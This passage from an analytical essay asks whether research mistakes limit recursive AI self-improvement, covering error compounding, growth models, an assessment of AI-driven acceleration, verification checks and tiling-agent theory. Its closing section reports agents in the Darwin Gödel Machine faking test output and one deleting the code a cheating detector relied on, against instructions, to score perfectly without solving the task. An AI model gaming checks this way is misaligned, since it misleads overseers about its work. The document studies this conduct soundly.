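Even the fall in risk may not be real. Zhao shows that we can't infer how risk changes within a task from a curve of this kind, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but higher in some tasks than in others. As tasks get longer, the success rate on hard tasks soon falls to almost zero, while the success rate on easy ones declines slowly. The combined curve drops steeply and then levels off, as it would if agents became more reliable as they worked.

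Zhao also found that models make more mistakes on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to do a series of simple sums, each using the result of the one before. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. The longer list of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the difference. A second model also did worse on the longer task, by 31.5 percentage points.

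Checking could prevent new mistakes as well as catch past ones. In Zhao's experiment, when the model received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. A system that confirmed an intermediate result could similarly start the next stretch afresh, with a lower chance of error.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found another reason why the error rate rises. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

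To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on the next turn, including the larger ones. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors. *Why Retrying Fails* describes a similar effect, but Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors and kept the task the same, so their evidence is much stronger.

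*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason step by step before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the record also helped the other models. Leading models now reason this way, so the finding probably applies less to them, but it may still apply to the small models that developers use for cheap, repetitive work.

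Sinha and colleagues also calculate how far a model gets before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to a given level s. If it makes errors at a constant rate p and never corrects them, the number of steps is

ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of completing about 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. A more capable system could gain a great deal from a modest reduction in errors while remaining far from perfect. Voting helped only slightly in their experiments, probably because the models voted on the result of many steps at once, which *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* was designed to avoid.

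All these formulas assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake, but agents often do. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and office software and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 without help, typically within two or three steps, though one recovery took 78. Newer models recovered more often. On the office and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

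In a study by Duan and colleagues, agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that recovered from none. Those that recovered from only some did no better, completing 18.0%. The comparison doesn't establish that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks probably produce errors that are easier to fix. But agents that fixed none of their errors still completed about one task in five, so many errors don't prevent success. These agents also saw the results of their actions on a screen almost immediately, whereas a researcher who has misread an experiment may see no sign of the mistake for months.

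### Growth when some changes do harm

In recursive self-improvement, a mistake can make the system worse without stopping it, and later improvements can outweigh the damage. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of cycles produce a change that raises the system's research ability by 10%. In a share q of cycles, a harmful change gets past the checks and lowers ability by 5%. All other cycles are dead ends. The average growth per cycle, measured in logarithms, is

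0.1 × ln(1.1) + q × ln(0.95)

This reaches zero when q is about 19%, so the system would stop advancing only if it accepted nearly two harmful changes for every real improvement. With no harmful changes, its ability doubles every 73 cycles. With harmful changes in 5% of cycles, doubling takes about 100 cycles, but growth is still exponential. In both cases, at least 85% of cycles achieve nothing.

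The result depends heavily on how much damage each harmful change does. Harmful changes in 4% of cycles are enough to cancel the growth if each one reduces the system's ability by 20%, and 1.4% of cycles are enough if each one halves it. The example also assumes that the checks keep working. A change that damaged the checks would let more harmful changes through in later cycles, so q would not stay constant.

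Checking takes time, but skipping it can slow progress. Suppose checks take up half of each cycle and keep harmful changes down to 1% of cycles. Without checks, the system could run twice as many cycles a month. But if harmful changes then got through in 10% of cycles, ability would grow slightly more slowly per month than with checks.

So far, nobody has found the harmful changes after the system accepted them. Suppose now that a later check exposes each one after a detection time of D months, and that the developers discard all the work done since. If the system runs N cycles a month, the number of useful cycles a month is

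N / (1 + qND)

If 1% of cycles introduce a harmful change and each such change takes a month to detect, a system running 10 cycles a month completes about 9 useful ones. At 100 cycles a month it completes 50, and at 1,000 only about 91. A faster system has more work to discard after each mistake, so the rate of useful cycles can't exceed 1/(qD), where q is the fraction of cycles that are harmful and D is the detection time. Here that limit is 100 a month.

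Premise 4 is right about a process like this, in which everything speeds up except the discovery of mistakes. But the limit rises tenfold if the system makes one-tenth as many uncaught mistakes, or if it finds them ten times as fast. If mistakes were found in three days, the system running a thousand cycles a month would have about 500 useful ones. It is also pessimistic to assume that all the work is discarded. After the scaling rule was corrected, for example, developers kept most of what they had learned while it was wrong.

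Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds delay into a more general model of the feedback loop. Whether the loop amplifies improvements depends on

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain, meaning how strongly better AI raises the productivity of further AI research. The share of that gain which survives testing and reaches the next system is χ, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and if R is below 1, its effect fades. Improvements also take time to feed back into research, a delay that Burtsev calls τ. Even with unlimited research effort, an improvement's effect can't grow faster than

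ln(R) / τ

The model has no separate term for mistakes, but work that fails its tests lowers χ, and time spent on testing lengthens τ. A weak loop is very sensitive to failed work. Suppose, again for illustration, that a/σ is 2. If 90% of the gain survives, R is 1.8. If only 60% survives, R is 1.2 and the maximum growth rate is about 70% lower. At 50%, R is 1 and the loop no longer amplifies anything.

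More checking can be worth the added delay when the loop is weak. Suppose a/σ is 2, the loop's delay is six months, and 60% of the gain survives. An extra month of checking that raised the surviving share to 65% would increase the maximum growth rate by about 23%. In a loop five times as strong, with a/σ at 10, the same month of checking would reduce the maximum rate by about 10%. A strong loop can grow quickly even when much of the work fails, so the added delay slows growth more than the higher surviving share speeds it up.

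Burtsev's scenarios include large losses. In the main set, only half of the potential gain survives at the start, though the share rises as AI becomes more capable. These scenarios also include a six-month delay. With the strongest feedback, the system still goes from broadly capable AI to superintelligence in less than half a year, compared with 72 years without feedback. With much weaker feedback, the transition takes about 53 years. Burtsev chose these values to show what the model can do, and nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ for a real laboratory. The scenarios show that a loop can be very fast while wasting much of its potential gain. They don't cover harmful changes that pass every test, because the model would count those as successes.

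## What AI-assisted research shows about mistakes and speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the combined effect of the gain, the losses and the rising difficulty of research. Anthropic's researchers and AI systems were still making many mistakes during that period, so the case bears directly on premise 4.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

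A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to the models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their systems.

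The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

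The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

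The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump fits the data quite well, but only if progress after the jump is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

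METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but its 80% figure for AI's share is a subjective estimate for October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a change in training methods as the cause instead. Progress across the industry had already accelerated once, in 2024, by an estimated 90% according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. If each company's rate doubled only once, Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same change in training methods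 arriving a year later.

The public evidence can't rule this out, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how much time the company loses to failed work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check METR's reasons. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

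For premise 4, how fast the models improved matters more than why. Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast as before, and the company didn't have to eliminate its mistakes first. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a twofold speedup is far short of a tenfold one, and mistakes that are tolerable at twice the old pace could still be a serious obstacle at ten times.

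### Why a large speedup for researchers becomes a small one for models

Anthropic's staff report a much larger speedup than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times. Anthropic thought the true figure for March was somewhat lower.

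Such polls are weak evidence. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test, under which a fourfold speedup means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. It called a speedup of that size very unlikely at the time.

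Output figures have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

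Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a large speedup for researchers could merely double the pace of model progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithmic progress has to triple, from one unit to three, for overall progress to double from two units to four. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

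Algorithmic research itself needs both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × E)

If the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't accelerate, labour has to increase fourfold to double the rate of algorithmic progress and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in total, close to the twelvefold average in the staff polls. The agreement is only suggestive, because the polls are very informal and the equal weights are an assumption.

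This calculation assumes no research mistakes. If it is roughly right, shared computing power and harder problems can explain most of the difference between 12 and 2, so that difference does not measure the share of work lost to errors. It also suggests that, although AI has made labour for experiments plentiful at Anthropic, a failed experiment still uses computing power, which is scarcer.

### Mistakes during the acceleration

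Claude often failed during this period, according to Anthropic's figures. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, it succeeded in about 26% of sessions soon after the acceleration began and in 76% six months later, in May 2026. A separate copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the figures may be too generous.

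The company also tested how well Claude chooses what to do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher began a detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher chose better. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

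These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that even Mythos Preview would make the better choice in most cases only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of such decisions. A model like this is more useful for questioning a researcher's plan than for replacing it.

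Claude does much better when a fixed test decides what counts as an improvement. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training. But they show how quickly trial and error can work when failed attempts can be discarded immediately.

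Making ideas easier to test also changes which ones people test. One researcher told METR that staff sometimes skipped ideas that needed a day or two of programming, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Many of the ideas they used to skip were probably less promising than the ones they tested. If so, a larger share of attempts could fail even as the number of discoveries rises.

AI has also made correcting mistakes faster, at least in some cases. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that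 a person would have needed four years. Anthropic chose these examples, and in both the fault was already visible, but they are still evidence against the assumption that finding and fixing mistakes would stay slow while everything else sped up.

### Three hundred and seventy-two results from four thousand problems

Mathematics is a clearer case of fast progress with a high failure rate. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI therefore published nothing on more than nine in ten of the problems.

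Nearly all of those failures were dead ends. A mathematician who spent a year on each problem and solved one in eleven would average one solution every eleven years. When a company can work on thousands of problems at once, the failures mainly use computing power and barely delay the successes.

False results were much rarer, as far as anyone has found. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A wrong sign can reverse an inequality and invalidate everything that follows from it. If the three manuscripts shared the faulty step, as their withdrawal for the same reason suggests, one small mistake spread to several results before anyone noticed.

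Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is only the share withdrawn after a day. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Human readers have to check the remaining papers, roughly 400, which may take months.

The case is also an imperfect model for AI research. A mathematician can often check a proof without any equipment, and attempts at 4,000 problems don't have to share one giant computer as training experiments do. But a research programme that fails more than 90% of the time can still produce hundreds of results if each attempt takes few resources and somebody can recognise the good ones.

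### The strength of the check

Chen and colleagues center their survey of AI self-improvement on how well results are checked. They rank checks in a "verification hierarchy", from formal checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. The right-hand column of this table gives an example of how a wrong result could pass each kind of check.

| Kind of check | How it works | How a wrong result could pass |
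|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | A program verifies every step of a proof | The proof is valid, but for a slightly different claim |
| Execution feedback | A computer runs the code or experiment | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Learned judge | Another model scores the result | The answer is fluent and persuasive but wrong |
| Self-assessment | The model reviews its own answer | The model misses the fault for the reason it made it |

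Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where results are easiest to check. Models that train on their own answers improve in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result, and do worse where it can't. Automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to verify. Systems that reward their own output learn to exploit flaws in how they judge it.

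For the lowest level of the hierarchy, the survey cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make a correct answer worse. Almost every new system in the survey that criticises its own work uses an outside signal, such as a test run or a document search, which makes it more reliable but somewhat less autonomous.

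Weak checks also lead to three kinds of failure. In a self-confirming loop, a system rewards its own mistakes and so learns to repeat them. In model collapse, a model that trains on its own output gradually loses the rarer parts of what it had learned. In diversity collapse, a system's answers become more alike, which leaves it with fewer ideas to try. All three can continue while the system's own scores improve.

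Chen and colleagues describe the link between checks and improvement qualitatively, without rating the strength of each check or calculating a correlation. One person classified the papers, 74% of them date from 2026, and companies' most advanced internal work appears only when they publish it. Researchers also need a good check to demonstrate an improvement, so some systems with weak checks may have improved in ways that nobody could prove. The pattern could therefore partly reflect what is easy to measure.

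It still agrees with Anthropic's results. Claude improved enormously at speeding up code, which was measured with a timer and correctness tests, but much less at choosing the next step in an investigation, which another copy of Claude judged. Chen and colleagues add that the hierarchy doesn't cover every part of choosing a research direction. A better check can help to decide whether a direction has succeeded, but somebody first has to choose what is worth checking.

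### Mistakes that take a long time to find

Large training runs are the hardest part of AI research to check quickly. Developers test changes on small models and then combine many of them in a large one. Suppose 20 changes each worked on small models, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing on the large one. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 36%. If the large model falls short, the team doesn't know which change was responsible, and it can't afford to repeat the run 20 times, leaving out a different change each time.

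The team can reduce this risk by testing changes at several intermediate model sizes and dropping those whose benefit shrinks as the model grows. This takes much less compute than repeating the full run, but it relies on the trend continuing at larger sizes. The mistaken scaling rule of 2020 came from a trend that seemed to hold across many small models.

In a recent Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents produced a result that didn't carry over well. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed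 the experiments and shared their findings with one another, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

The result "didn't transfer cleanly" to the full-size models that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents had found methods that worked very well in their experimental setting. The problem did not show up in their own score, but Anthropic discovered it by trying the result on larger models. A team would have lost some time if it had treated the 97% as provisional, and could have lost much more if it had built its next system around that result.

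Some checks also become slower as models become more capable. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a successor could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, and Anthropic expects models to complete tasks that take weeks in 2027 if the trend continues. To measure this, evaluators need suitable tasks and usually have to find out how long skilled people take to do them. Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

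Other faults appear only in use. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so most would still have reached users. Tests in the outside world can also take a fixed amount of time. Anthropic gives the example of a drug whose effects appear over decades, and no amount of intelligence can reveal them sooner. Most AI research doesn't have to wait that long, but testing whether a model stays useful during a six-month project may take much of the six months.

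### Measures that mislead

A fast check is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Faster research can make this worse because each extra attempt is another chance to find a weakness in the measure.

Suppose one candidate change in a thousand exploits a bug in the test and gets an enormous score without making the model better. A team that tries ten candidates has about a 1% chance of including one of these. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and to almost 100% with 10,000. If the team always adopts the candidate with the highest score, it would eventually do worse by searching more.

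Ordinary measurement noise does less harm, because it exaggerates progress without stopping it. Suppose the real differences between candidates and the random errors in their scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of ten candidates will, on average, score 2.2 points above the mean but really be 1.1 above it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score 4.6 above and really be 2.3 above. Half of the apparent gain is luck in both cases, but the real gain still grows with the number of candidates.

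A second test can expose both problems if it played no part in choosing the winner and doesn't contain the same bug. It becomes less effective if researchers check it so often that they begin to select for it too. Patel's suggestion of looking for improvements on many unrelated measures works the same way.

Even real improvement can be narrower than it looks. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and less consistently improved accuracy to the original. A reader who judged only the English might think a translation had become much better when its errors of meaning remained.

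The same doubt applies to METR's figure of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, and that METR considers the link between these scores and wider usefulness uncertain. The acceleration could therefore be smaller in open-ended work than on well-specified tasks. Research is largely open-ended, so a smaller acceleration there would mean that better models speed up the next improvement less.

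Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into better or larger releases, some may have been waiting for a person to review it, and some was probably useless. The study shows that coding activity can rise several times faster than releases, but it gives no reason to attribute the whole gap to mistakes.

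Anthropic has noticed a similar delay in its own work. As its staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. This supports the sceptics' view that faster production doesn't automatically mean faster progress. But the pace of Anthropic's models still roughly doubled, and the company can try to relieve the bottleneck now that it knows where it is.

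Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper worry in *Could AI slow science?* is that AI will entrench wrong theories by improving their predictions, as epicycles did in astronomy. The equivalent in AI research would be a design that keeps improving because thousands of agents adjust it, while a better design gets little computing power. Every result could be correct, so checking each one more strictly wouldn't help.

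Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI systems are already good at that kind of work. A field could therefore speed up a great deal within its current approach, even if AI were no better than people at recognising that the approach was wrong. It is unknown how far the field could go before it needed a new idea. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that observers of AI disagree. Some expect AI's growing role in research to lead to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

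## When a mistake changes the system that must find it

If a system makes a harmful change to itself, the system that has to find the fault also contains it. This is the strongest reason to think that recursive self-improvement needs almost error-free research.

Ordinary tests should reveal a modification that only makes a system less capable. A modification that damages the system's judgement is the main threat to speed, because the system may then accept one bad modification after another. A modification that changes the system's goals might not slow progress, since a system with the wrong goals could still become better at AI research, but it could make fast progress dangerous.

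### A billion modifications

Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving system must avoid having an independent chance of corrupting its goals at each modification, because over a billion modifications even a small chance would make corruption nearly certain. If the chance were one in a million each time, a billion modifications would produce about a thousand failures on average, and by the chain formula the chance of none would be effectively zero. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any failure, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per modification.

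He thought such rates might be achievable. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that strong guarantees may be possible because computer chips behave almost deterministically. In the draft of a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) used chip design as a model. A manufacturer can't patch the circuits of a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct. People guide the proof and a computer checks it, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten.

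No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply correctly, because they choose designs they can understand. A self-improving system could likewise reject any successor it couldn't verify, though it would miss some good ones. This approach doesn't suit today's language models well, because developers train them instead of designing them part by part, and nobody understands in detail how they work.

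The argument also depends heavily on the number of modifications, and a system that couldn't safely make a billion of them could make fewer. At the pace that Genewein and colleagues assume, five years of progress in algorithms amount to five successive threefold improvements. If each came from one new system, and each new system had a 1% chance of corrupted goals, the total risk would be about 5%. That would be alarming if a failure meant losing control of the system, but it wouldn't make fast progress unlikely.

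The failure rate might fall as well. If it started at 1% and dropped tenfold with each new system, the total chance of failure would be only about 1.1%, however many systems followed. But the rate would fall like this only if each system were better than the last at checking its successor, and a system with damaged judgement might be worse at this.

The failures don't have to be independent either. A flaw in the way a system evaluates modifications is either present or absent, so a run of good modifications is some evidence that it is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that ruins half of all modifications. After ten good modifications, that chance falls to about 0.01%. If the flaw ruins only one modification in a thousand, the chance falls only to 9.9%. Experience therefore rules out large flaws quickly and small ones very slowly. This evidence is available only if someone can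 tell which modifications were good.

One reason to doubt that a small failure rate must lead to disaster is that a later version of the system might find and repair a fault that its designers missed. The usual counterargument is that a bug in the part of the system that finds bugs may prevent its own detection, or cause the system to add more bugs.

A system is more likely to make such repairs to its abilities than to its goals. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with correct arithmetic, and a system whose plans fail has reason to look for the fault. There is no similar pressure towards the goal its designers intended, because a system with a different goal would have no reason to regard the difference as a fault.

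### Proof before every modification

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a system that would modify itself only when it could prove that the change was beneficial. One program works on the machine's tasks while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, or statements accepted without proof. These describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function, a formula that scores outcomes.

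The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but it must first prove that switching now would give a higher expected score than keeping the old code and searching for longer. Without that comparison, it might accept a small improvement that prevented a much larger one later.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Most useful changes in AI research are hard to prove beneficial, because their value depends on facts known only from experiments. No axiom implies that one network design will learn from text faster than another. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some beneficial changes would have no proof.

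AI systems have become far better at finding formal proofs, which would make the search easier. But if the utility function failed to capture what the designers wanted, the machine could make a series of changes that were provably beneficial by that function but that the designers would consider harmful.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem, which arises when a system that acts only on proofs tries to build a successor that does the same. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that share its way of reasoning, and those successors can approve their own in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between such agents as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

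Suppose that agent A uses a set of axioms and rules called T, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building B, which uses T as well but runs on faster hardware. A can't list everything B will do, because the point of building B is to solve problems that A can't. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. B will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
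2. So for every action B takes, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
3. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. So every action B takes will be safe.

A can establish the first two steps by examining B's code. A also has to prove the third in T, however obvious it looks, and for that T would have to prove that its own theorems are true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible in general. If T can prove that a statement is true provided T proves it, then T can already prove the statement. So if A could prove step 3 for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones. As long as T is reliable, A can't complete the argument and has to reject B, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

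An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker rules, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before. If the first agent's rules are ten levels above the weakest, it can start a line of ten generations before the levels run out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions themselves, and later work removed parts of the obstacle. But in 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that an attempt to avoid the problem could cause another. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. It waits because it can prove that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. An agent that trusts its successors too easily can therefore fail even though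 no single step looks wrong.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used probability instead of proof. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It learns to treat its future probabilities as more reliable than its current ones, roughly as a person expects to know more next year. But the method needs far too much computing to be practical, and it describes how to form beliefs, not how to choose actions or successor systems.

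*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to proof with an idea that first appeared 13 years earlier. The agent proves that proofs of the safety of its successor's actions will exist, rather than proving that the actions will be safe. This seems to be enough for a basic form of tiling. Someone still has to trust that T's proofs are true, but the agent doesn't have to prove it.

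In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for logically omniscient agents, which know every consequence of what they believe. No real system is logically omniscient, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if an agent is slightly wrong about which action its future self will find best. The error carries over to the guarantee at the same size, and unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, it remains a permanent obstacle.

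None of this prevents recursive self-improvement in practice. Developers replace one model with another based on test results, without proving that the new one is trustworthy. The Löbian obstacle limits a method that might have achieved Yudkowsky's tiny failure rates. The later results ease that limit for idealised agents with explicit goals, but nobody has shown how to apply them to a trained neural network, whose goals aren't written down.

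### Tests and an archive instead of proofs

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with tests. It begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness. Chen and colleagues define the harness as everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the harness but not the language model.

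In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and those that have had few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems. If the version still works and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

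After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to try several solutions and choose among them.

A variant without an archive, which always modified its latest version, improved much less. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so keeping only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The archive also limited the damage from bad changes, because later rounds could start from an undamaged version. The system more than doubled its scores despite making many harmful changes.

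The agents also cheated. Some wrote text that looked like the output of a test program they had never run, then treated it as evidence that their code worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system fix this by scoring agents with a detector that looked for certain markers in the record of tool use. Although the researchers had told it not to, one agent deleted the code that produced the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

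The researchers found the trick by reading the agent's code and tracing its ancestry, which they could do because the agent couldn't alter the archive or their access to it. The agent also couldn't change the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents or the underlying model. The experiment shows that a system can improve despite many harmful changes when its main evaluator is protected. It is much weaker evidence about a system that can modify everything.

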